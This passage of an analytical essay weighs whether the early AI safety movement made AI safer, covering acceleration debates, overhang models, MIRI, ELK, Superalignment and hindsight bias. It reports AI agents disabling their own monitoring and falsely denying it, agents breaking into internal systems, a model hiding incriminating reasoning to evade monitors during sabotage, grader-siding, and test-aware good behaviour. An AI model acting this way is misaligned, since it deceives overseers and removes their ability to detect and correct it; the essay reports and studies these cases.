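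The documents from 2015 support a more modest version of the claim. Altman's released emails about founding the company don't mention Yudkowsky, and in a blog post that February he recommended Bostrom, whose book draws on Yudkowsky's ideas. Altman had also asked the head of Yudkowsky's institute to read his drafts. Yudkowsky most likely influenced Altman mainly through other people. "More than anyone else" is hard to defend because others invented the methods, trained the models and paid for the chips.

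Removing Yudkowsky alone would also have changed less than removing the whole circle. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence before 2000 and would probably have published a book on it eventually. Other people had reached similar conclusions independently. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and *Timeline of AI safety* notes that the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of AGI at length in a 2004 book that seems to owe nothing to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But Posner didn't build an institute, a yearly conference or a network of donors around his warning, and no leading AI company traces its origins to it.

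## Would AI be safer today without the early AI risk movement?

The people who warned about AI risk helped start three companies that now race one another, so critics argue that the world would be safer if the warnings had never come. Defenders reply that someone would have scaled up language models anyway, a little later, with nobody prepared. The warnings probably did more good than harm, but it is much harder to defend the decision of some who believed them to build frontier AI companies. Both judgements depend mainly on what people would have done with the extra time if language models had been scaled up later.

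### The case that it did harm

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a research programme for newcomers to AI safety, made a detailed version of this case in 2025. He argued that the researchers who went on to lead Anthropic had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists". They scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, published how they did it, and then started a competitor. Ellen thinks these steps brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing the researchers did later could make up for it. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

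Karen Hao's history of OpenAI supports part of this. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, which softened his opposition to Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, brought DeepMind a memo arguing for scaling up language models, and GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which any competitor could read.

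Ellen also says that each time safety-minded people came to distrust one developer, they supplied staff and money to a new competitor. He admits that his essay is unbalanced and that people outside the safety community also drove the scaling.

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, has voiced similar doubts about his own strategy. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but that "Plan A failed". He had welcomed a safety-focused company but also thought of it as "proliferation". Salon (2024) goes further and says Tallinn's money was crucial in starting and fuelling the race, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his stake of about 1% in DeepMind.

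Tallinn told Ellen that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money from venture capitalists, and that he spends his returns on safety. But he accepted that investors should also ask what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way invested. The whole group's support may have made a considerable difference even if his money alone made little.

### What Ellen's critics said

One commenter agreed with Ellen that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI progress with no direct safety benefit, but still thought it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive sooner. The commenter argued that if nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the leading companies would not care about AI risk, and progress would be faster once it began because computers would be more powerful by then.

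The two traced their disagreement to whether practical safety work at AI companies can succeed. Ellen doubts that anyone can keep a fully autonomous, self-modifying system under control indefinitely. On that view, having careful people at the frontier achieves very little, and the priority is to prevent or delay such systems. Someone who thinks safety work can succeed has reason to want both careful developers and more time.

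Another commenter compared spending on AI with spending on safety. By Ellen's own figure, companies and investors put more than $600 billion a year into AI, while safety spending is less than $200 million, a ratio of at least 3,000 to 1. Doubling safety spending is therefore far easier than noticeably changing the larger sum. This is a good argument for someone choosing a safety job today, but it doesn't excuse what happened in 2020, when the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors and a safety-minded researcher could make up a noticeable share of the effort at the frontier.

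### A quieter route to powerful AI

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, imagined a history in which nobody took powerful AI seriously. In his "quiet AGI timeline", DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models as dull business infrastructure, years later than they actually did and without much training on human preferences.

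The models cause ordinary problems. A telecoms company's AI agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, tells customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, and the industry responds to such incidents by adding monitoring screens. Chipmaking technology has spread to many firms because nobody thought it needed guarding. When companies notice that scaling works, they can put billions of dollars and 2027 hardware into it. By 2028 AI is nearly as capable as a fast forecast for the real world predicts, but hardly anyone has studied how to control it.

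Manheim says that none of this is evidence. He wrote the story to challenge an equally fictional one, in which removing the movement gives the world more time and otherwise changes little. His story does that well, but it assumes that AI development would catch up quickly after a late start and that companies would learn little from their failures, which are the two most disputed points.

One reader thought a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like the real one, with progress six months to a year behind by 2025. Computer scientists already knew about the Turing test, Deep Blue's chess victory and Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and many of them wanted to build thinking machines. Manheim replied that technologies don't advance on a fixed schedule. He said solar power languished for a couple of decades when there was little excitement or market pressure behind it.

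### Better habits of reasoning?

Some members of the safety community credit Yudkowsky and other early writers with tying concern about AI to an interest in sound reasoning. They argue that without these writers, people would still have become worried about AI, but panic, loyalty to allies and catchy ideas would have led them into useless work.

Others in the discussion were less sure. One pointed out that many subcultures consider themselves unusually virtuous, so members should discount their own impression of the community. Another thought the community had mostly attracted people who were already careful thinkers, rather than making people more careful. A third thought that colleagues who work for AI companies and avoid criticising them show the same faults that the early writers had supposedly prevented.

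The public record has some evidence that the community debates its mistakes openly. Ellen published his attack on a forum the community runs, and one of the investors he criticised answered him there in detail. Christiano published an estimate of how much harm his own work had done. But open debate did not stop the community from supporting one AI company after another.

### Would someone else have scaled up language models?

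Fear of AI had little to do with the main technical ideas behind language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design most language models use, in 2017 while working on machine translation. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, also at Google, had tried a version of generative pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radford combined the two in GPT-1 in June 2018, and four months later Google released BERT, a pretrained transformer with a different training task. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had already reported in 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow.

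Safety-minded people added a willingness to spend heavily on these ideas before anyone had shown that they were worth the money. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 raised AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT did. Amodei's team had pushed hard for the earlier step.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much such steps matter in general. Christiano thinks underlying conditions, such as the technology and the demand for it, explain most of what happens, while Habryka gives more weight to particular events. In the same exchange, Christiano mentioned Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. That example fits Habryka's view better, because Google had the money, the chips and the transformer but still let a much smaller company go first.

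The movement therefore probably brought capable language models forward by six months to four years. Two years is a reasonable central guess, since a model like GPT-3 would probably have arrived one to two years later if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2, and later still if OpenAI had never existed. The speedup of a few weeks that people have attributed to ChatGPT's release is a separate and much smaller effect.

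### Would a later start have been steeper?

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that AI developers don't yet know how to use or aren't yet willing to use. It lets developers who start scaling late scale quickly. Some people at OpenAI gave this as a reason to move early. Christiano later judged that the effect had been real, and guessed that it mattered more than all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

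*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, while computing power doubles every six months. A developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees the rest for safety research.

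A less careful developer could keep using half and go faster. Suppose, as in one of Gan's examples, that quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research. Research speed then doubles every year, and for a developer that starts d years late, the model implies that the period lasts

T = log₂[ 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / 2^d ] years.

With no delay, this gives 1.5 years. Starting two years late cuts it to about 6.5 months. The developer then finishes only about a year later than it would have without the delay (24 + 6.5 − 18 = 12.5 months), and everyone else has about a third as long to react along the way.

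*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar effect when rivals agree to pause. In its model, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months after both have kept to it for two years. The result is almost the same, 5.80 months, if the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18.

This argument is weakest in assuming that computing power would have kept growing at the same rate. Ellen argues that early scaling created much of the demand for AI chips, and so helped to create the hardware that the argument assumes would have been sitting idle. He is at least partly right. Without language models, gamers and cryptocurrency miners would have kept buying better chips, but they would not have paid for today's data centres. If computing power had doubled only once a year during the two-year wait, the period would last about 11 months and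 end about 17 months late. On these assumptions, the overhang cancels between a quarter and a half of the delay, which weakens the case for net harm but does not overturn it.

### Would product failures have taught the same lessons?

Companies fix faults that embarrass them, but the fixes may not prevent similar faults later. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day because users had provoked it into posting racist messages. Seven years later, the company made much the same mistake with its Bing chatbot.

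Without the early AI risk movement, other critics would still have pressed for caution. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published a paper warning that ever-larger language models would spread bias and consume too much energy. By then Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. Ellen thinks AI would be safer if companies had listened to such critics and tested each product for a defined purpose, as makers of medical devices must. He may be right about everyday harms. But if Google wouldn't listen to its own researchers, it is hard to see why these critics would have had more influence without the AI risk movement.

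The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence that failures can change what companies do, but the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI let in afterwards already had experience. After a similar accident in the world Manheim imagines, companies would first have had to work out what to look for and train people to find it.

Some dangers also cause no failures to learn from until it is too late. If a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, it looks like a good product, so few people would have searched for hidden misbehaviour without the movement.

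### How much good would the movement have to have done?

Suppose the movement brought powerful AI forward by two years, and each year of delay would have cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. To have made the world safer overall, it must have cut the risk in other ways by more than

2 years × 1 point per year = 2 points.

If the risk would otherwise have been 20%, that means removing a tenth of it. Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

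| Assumption | Years brought forward | Points of risk cut by a year's delay | Points needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Small acceleration | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Large acceleration | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Overhang cancels half the delay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardly anyone uses the time for safety | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Many researchers use the time well | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A later start is more dangerous | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

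In the last row, the movement comes out ahead even if its other effects raised the risk by almost a point.

The answer depends mostly on the value of a year's delay, which varies more than the length of the acceleration and can even be negative. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains why. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to the risk from current models. The paper measures the value of a month's delay by how much it lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. If the total risk is 20%, lowering it by one percentage point per year of delay corresponds to a drop in cumulative hazard of only about 0.001 per month of delay.

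Time could be worth far more than that if developers used it well. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Delaying each milestone by at most a year and putting all spare computing power into safety research leaves an 8% chance, even if that research is less productive than the scenario's main estimate. But under this policy, customers would get no service for the first two years. The inputs are also a forecasting group's judgements, because nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

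Critics of the movement can't assume such large gains from delay if their scenario leaves out the people who would have used the extra time. Without the early warnings, two extra years would have brought better computer security and some academic work on reliability, but very little research on controlling powerful AI. A gain of about 0.2 points a year seems right, which puts the threshold at 0.4 points for the two years. The movement probably cleared that threshold, because it trained most of the people who now test whether models evade their overseers.

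The critics have a stronger case if they compare what happened with a movement that published its warnings and did its research but refused to build frontier models. Researchers could then have used the two extra years, each of which might have cut the risk by three points. To outweigh that, the companies' founders would need to have used their position at the frontier to cut the risk by more than six points. They can point to Anthropic's biological safeguards and audits of its own models, and to the early access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside testers. Those are real benefits, but six points would be a large reduction for them to achieve, especially since competition has already led both companies to weaken their safety promises.

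## How did the safety community's own plans and predictions turn out?

The safety community's written plans and predictions are easier to check than its total effect, which can only be estimated by guessing what would have happened without it. Its members were much better at predicting that AI would become important than at predicting the results of their own work. Their most ambitious research programmes fell short. Improvised methods for making current models behave as intended worked better than many people expected, though they ran into difficulties in 2026.

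### Being right and making a difference

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism and found that most people there wanted to talk about AI. The people he met included Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer who later founded Redwood Research. Matthews warned in Vox that a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, computer scientists and financial institutions would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted any argument that relied on extrapolating far ahead.

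Matthews now gives this community's forecasts much more weight. He cites predictions for 2025 that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. Their main mistake was underestimating AI companies' revenue. But this is one good year from two forecasters, and Matthews chose them after the results were known. He also works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds much of the field. His broader point still holds, because committing a career to AI in 2015, before the transformer existed, was a risky decision that turned out well.

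A sceptic replied in the comments that AI might have developed much the same way without the safety community. Films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and customers would have pushed companies to make their models reliable and understandable. The sceptic couldn't name a breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood. One defender listed better-staffed government institutes, outside evaluators and training programmes. Another reader pointed out that this didn't answer the objection, because everything listed was a means to safety, and some of it might have happened anyway.

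A different commenter offered a rough test of whether customer demand alone explained interpretability research. If it did, all the large developers should be doing it. A quick, crude search of citations suggested that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did the most, followed by OpenAI, with other companies far behind. This roughly matched an outside rating of how seriously each company took safety, though publishing interpretability research probably improves a company's rating. Customer demand is still a hard way to explain the differences, since all these companies sell to similar customers.

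### The plan from 2024

In April 2026 Lawrence Chan published a three-part review of the plan he and his colleagues had been following two years earlier. The plan began with buying time, mainly through developers' promises to pause if their models became dangerous. During that time, developers would build AI systems good enough to do research, and keep them under control long enough to use them. The control methods could be improvised, as long as they worked on systems that made researchers two or three times as productive. People would then use the AI's work to solve the remaining technical and political problems. Chan thought this last stage had received the least attention, and that many people had hoped to improvise it.

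A commenter rightly objected that this was the plan of people around Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley, and that others had deliberately maintained different plans. By 2024, for example, MIRI was already campaigning for a worldwide halt. But the people around Constellation included many advisers to developers and governments, so their plan is a good one to assess.

| Part of the plan | Chan's view in April 2026 | What happened by December |
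|---|---|---|
| Get developers to promise conditional pauses | Unlikely to work | OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training |
| Put people and money into Anthropic | Anthropic is competitive, but the community has lost its independence | Anthropic is still among the leaders |
| Develop tests of dangerous models | Many results probably hold in real use | OpenAI found serious failures that its tests had missed |
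| Find practical ways to align and control current models | Better than expected | Some agents disabled their own monitoring |
| Explore ambitious research for AI to continue later | No large payoff | No public breakthrough |

Chan also thought AI was advancing faster than the plan had allowed for, and that a hostile American government had made policy work much harder. He estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. He found this sad even if it was the right strategy, because a mistake by one company could now mislead most of the field. He claimed that the community no longer existed independently of Anthropic, which commenters called an exaggeration. One thought the claim was plausible for technical research but false for policy and forecasting.

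### How Chan's hopes fared

In the last part, *Have we already lost?* (2026), Chan answered no. One of his main reasons was that nobody had seen AI models deliberately sabotage a developer's internal processes. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems during the Hugging Face incident. In October, OpenAI described two more cases, both in routine programming work.

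An agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team on 3 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed monitoring from a program it was moving to a new system, to match an example it was copying. The agent then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

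These cases don't clearly refute Chan, who was talking about deliberate sabotage. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Misreading an instruction is not sabotage, but the false denial is harder to explain as a misreading. A company that depends on monitoring is also at risk if agents remove it for any reason.

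Chan was also encouraged that models' written reasoning, the notes they produce before answering, remained fairly honest and useful for monitoring, but he warned that this might not last. Later in 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In tests, Astra could keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning and get past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

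His claim that many test results hold up in real use also looks weaker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring access. This is roughly how improvised safety is supposed to work, but it requires the first failures to be mild enough to learn from.

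Chan was also reassured that most companies' safety teams had survived. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This was the team most closely tied to OpenAI's safety framework, though its work may continue elsewhere in the company, and one closure doesn't disprove a claim about most teams.

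Other hopes turned out better. Chan expected people to respond more sensibly to concrete dangers than to abstract arguments, and gave Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Within two months, the American government, which he had described as hostile to AI safety, set up voluntary testing because of that model. He also thought European governments had become more willing to act against American AI companies, though so far the European Commission has only asked questions.

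He was probably too pessimistic about pauses. Mowshowitz quotes a report in which Altman said that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The company had paused Astra's training for two weeks and was holding back a larger run until new safeguards were ready. So a developer stopped when it saw danger, as envisioned in the 2024 plan, but only after the Hugging Face break-in. Altman gave misalignment as the reason, rather than a written threshold.

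### MIRI's mathematics

A much older plan was MIRI's attempt to work out the mathematics of intelligent machines before anyone built them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that testing could never be enough for a system smarter than its testers, because the system might behave differently in situations they hadn't imagined. It argued that developers would also need to understand why the system should behave well.

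MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect chess as a search through a tree of every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers could use the description to understand what their shortcuts should approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of intelligence in general and listed six topics to study.

One topic was how a machine should learn about a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff had solved a simpler version, in which an observer outside the world receives a stream of ones and zeros and predicts what comes next. The observer considers every program that might be producing the stream and gives each program p a starting weight of

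w(p) = 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight, so the observer prefers simple explanations. It then discards every program whose output doesn't match the stream. No computer can carry out this procedure in full, but it defines what good prediction would be. An AI system, however, runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict. It should consider only worlds in which it exists, and nobody knew how to define that set or assign weights to its members.

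Soares and Fallenstein accepted that starting early risked producing irrelevant work, but thought that doing nothing was riskier. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, gave this kind of mathematics about a 10% chance of being very helpful. He had found no case where such a complete mathematical description had helped anyone fix a real AI system. Few outside researchers were enthusiastic either, although some had taken up other MIRI topics, such as how to build a system that lets people correct it. Dewey thought training AI systems on human reasoning and feedback was more promising, a view he took largely from Christiano. Developers later used that approach, though a single result can't show whether 10% was the right number.

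By then MIRI had also begun a new, more practical research programme, which became its main focus. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on it, and MIRI's leaders concluded that the programme had largely failed. MIRI's next strategy update (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That June its mathematical team left to work independently. MIRI said its leaders had lost confidence that the team's work would produce significant results in time.

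MIRI gave up on the mathematics because of timing, but the idea also faced another obstacle. Nobody knows how to connect MIRI's equations to what the huge neural networks behind language models learn. Another twenty years would have helped only if someone had made that connection. One commenter thought it too early to despair, because only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem. MIRI published so little of the programme that began in 2017 that outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or whether secrecy kept anyone from improving them.

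### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published a research problem for ARC, Christiano's research centre. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The picture would look normal, but the system's internal workings might still represent the theft. The problem is how to train the system to report what those internal workings represent about the diamond.

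Ordinary training can't guarantee that a system will say what it knows. The system could instead learn to say what a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers are the same in every case people can check, so rewarding correct answers doesn't favour honesty. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, meaning that nobody could describe a plausible system that would defeat it. It held a contest, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes, but nobody found a full solution.

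A year later Collin Burns and colleagues tested a more modest approach on real language models. They turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no", and trained a probe to give each a probability of being true. They used no correct answers. Training only minimised

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities. The first term is zero when they add up to one, as they should for opposite statements. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25. On average, the probe's answers were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own. Researchers at Google DeepMind later showed that the probe could just as easily pick up something else that is consistent, such as the opinion of a character in the text.

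Chan lists ARC's programme among the ambitious research that hasn't produced large benefits. It has failed so far mostly because its goal, a guarantee against every possible system, may be impossible. The practical question of how to find what a model has computed but not reported is still useful. Anthropic's researchers faced that question when they used a natural language autoencoder to find out why Claude had ignored a rigged calculator.

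### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the main technical problems of aligning superhuman AI within four years. The team's plan, like the one Chan described, relied on building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that month.

The team lasted ten months. MIRI reports that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both leaders left. According to MIRI, Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never came close to receiving its 20% share of computing power.

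The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that supply doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be

0.2 / 2³ = 2.5%

of the total by 2026. By contrast, The Next Web reports that OpenAI has since accepted a 20% overhead for new safety monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as an added cost during development. Twenty units of monitoring for every hundred of other work is about 17% of the total (20/120), a far larger share than the research team would have had by now. Monitoring catches bad behaviour rather than solving alignment, however, and it didn't catch a campaign that agents carried on for two months on a public website.

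Superalignment was mainly an institutional failure. Its best-known result, from a group led by Burns, was encouraging. To simulate people supervising an AI system smarter than they are, the researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the weaker model. This was a long way from aligning a superintelligence, but the team had used less than a quarter of its four years. Leike took the same agenda to Anthropic, and the original deadline isn't until July 2027.

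### What insiders thought had gone wrong

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, published the results.

| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too heavily on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
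| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring to a few prominent thinkers | 4 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting public outreach and policy | 3 |

These are minimum numbers, because the conversations covered different topics and an expert who didn't mention a mistake may still have considered it one. McLean chose people for their seniority and variety of views, but also for how easy they were to reach. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. One of the experts, Adam Gleave, founded FAR.AI.

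Later evidence has supported the abstract arguments more than many of the experts did. Bostrom claimed in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximise its reward. Alex Turner objected that this might prove true of some systems but was not a basic property of the method. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 have since found that the model increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. Bostrom had identified a real danger, but experiments were needed to show when it appears and how strong it is. Evan Hubinger thought in 2023 that the best new work was all experimental, but he defended MIRI's earlier theory, arguing that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

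The complaint about insularity has held up better. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose researchers often share offices, homes and funders, and publish on their own forums instead of in journals. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. This closeness has advantages, including faster publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But when the same few people fund, carry out and review the research, a mistaken assumption can spread through all of it. The 2024 plan had this weakness, since several of its parts depended on developers keeping voluntary promises.

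Only three experts said the community had neglected policy and the public, but that neglect may have been one of its most serious mistakes. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general distrust of governments. Holly Elmore thought researchers had persuaded themselves that the technical work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world. MIRI's experience supports this criticism. After two decades of speaking mostly to technical audiences, it was surprised in 2023 by how seriously policymakers and the public took its warnings. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to large training runs was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

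## Could the contributions that mattered have been picked out in advance?

A careful funder could probably have guessed which ideas companies or governments would use, because most of those ideas already had a customer or a government looking for a policy. Guessing which ideas would have a large counterfactual effect was much harder, because few other people were pursuing most of those ideas, and the same was true of the failures.

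### Why the past looks predictable

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias*, five groups estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four groups had each heard that a different one of these outcomes had happened, so at least three had heard something false. The fifth group heard no outcome.

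On average, people who hadn't been told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant, and people were largely unaware of this. In two further experiments, Fischhoff found that people who had been told the outcome overestimated what they would have known without being told, and what other people had known.

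FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. However, a 2004 review by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest effect overall. The bias is therefore probably real but less dependable than the original paper suggests.

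Hindsight makes RLHF easy to misremember. OpenAI's 2019 summariser, which copied text from its source, looks like an early step towards a great success now that we know about ChatGPT. But a funder reading about it at the time could reasonably have chosen to fund something else.

### How far back to look

Another weakness of retrospective studies is that they usually start from successes. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) looked for the research behind 20 American weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Teams of specialists compared each system with its predecessor, picked out what was new, and interviewed one person after another until they reached whoever had the original idea. They documented 710 "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

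Of the 710 events, 91% were research in technology and 9% were research in science. At most two events, less than a third of 1%, came from people who mainly wanted to extend the bounds of knowledge. Many readers took this as a verdict against basic research.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, responded to the early results by commissioning *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study covered five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying reactive molecules). About 70% of the key events in their development were research with no particular application in mind, and the study concluded that all five originated in such research.

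The two studies looked back over very different periods. Project Hindsight generally stopped at about 1945, though it let in some science from as early as 1935. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. By 20 years before an innovation, 70% of its events without a practical aim had already happened, compared with 38% of those in research with a practical mission. Suppose that all the remaining events followed the second pattern. Out of 100 events, a 20-year window would then keep

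70 × 0.30 = 21 without a practical aim, and 30 × 0.62 ≈ 19 others.

The share of basic research would drop from 70% to about 53%, so the shorter window explains some of the disagreement, but far from all of it. The studies also drew the line between science and technology differently, and each agency's study favoured the kind of research the agency funded.

Project Hindsight's own report rejected the popular interpretation of its findings. It noted that someone who didn't know wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids was unlikely to have invented the transistor. It also said that some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used in a weapon, so a study that looked back only to 1945 would miss most of it.

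The choice of time window matters just as much for AI safety. In a history of RLHF that starts in 2017, most of the credit goes to OpenAI and DeepMind. One that starts in the late 2000s has to include TAMER, and one that starts in 1952 has to include Bradley and Terry. Only about twelve years have passed since MIRI's 2014 agenda, which is too soon to write off its mathematics by the standards of TRACES, although MIRI was working to a deadline and the researchers TRACES studied were not.

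Project Hindsight did find that successful research had some features in common: a recognised need, educated people with ideas, money to pay them, and a way for them to reach the eventual users. In a sample of important scientific contributions by people who weren't recognised experts, the researchers had disagreed with their peers about the best approach, moved away and found new funding. The report concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. This is sensible advice, but the study examined only research that somebody had used, so it can't show how many other researchers broke with their peers, found new funding and turned out to be wrong.

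### Counting the field's history

A dataset compiled in 2026 includes more of AI safety's failures. It covers 323 events, 129 people and organisations, and 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, and it counts papers by year. Its main finding is that research directions rarely get money and attention at the same time. Interpretability received about $1 million in recorded grants and had about 37 times as many papers as the field's average number of papers per dollar would predict. In governance, money came before publications.

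The dataset also shows that research directions seldom end, and that more often another field absorbs them. The dataset's last event for reward modelling is from 2017, but papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became a standard part of machine learning. Someone choosing projects in 2020 from a list of recent events might have dismissed reward modelling just before companies adopted it.

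These findings depend heavily on what the dataset includes. The interpretability figure excludes what Anthropic and Google spent on their own teams, and the $50 million investors put into Goodfire, which the dataset counts separately. In one of its series, governance grants total $3.6 million in 2021, although Open Philanthropy recommended about $47 million for CSET alone that year. The evaluations total of $97 million omits the $17 million METR received through the Audacious Project. The dataset also classifies Britain's £100 million taskforce as field-building. Counting it under evaluations instead would raise the evaluations total to about $222 million.

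Event counts are even weaker evidence. Excluding grants, the dataset has five events before 2013 and 82 from 2024 to mid-2026. The field grew, but the compiler also searched the recent years in much more detail and warns that the counts partly reflect this. Project Hindsight's coverage was also uneven. Its teams thought they had found over 95% of the relevant events for two naval mines but only 20% for a cargo aircraft.

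### What funders learned from scoring themselves

Writing down a forecast before the result is known is a good protection against hindsight bias. Open Philanthropy's staff often record forecasts about grants, such as a 70% chance that a group will reach a milestone within a year. In 2022 Open Philanthropy published a study of these forecasts. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 743 had come due and been scored.

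The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that things staff called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Staff were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%. A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared error:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

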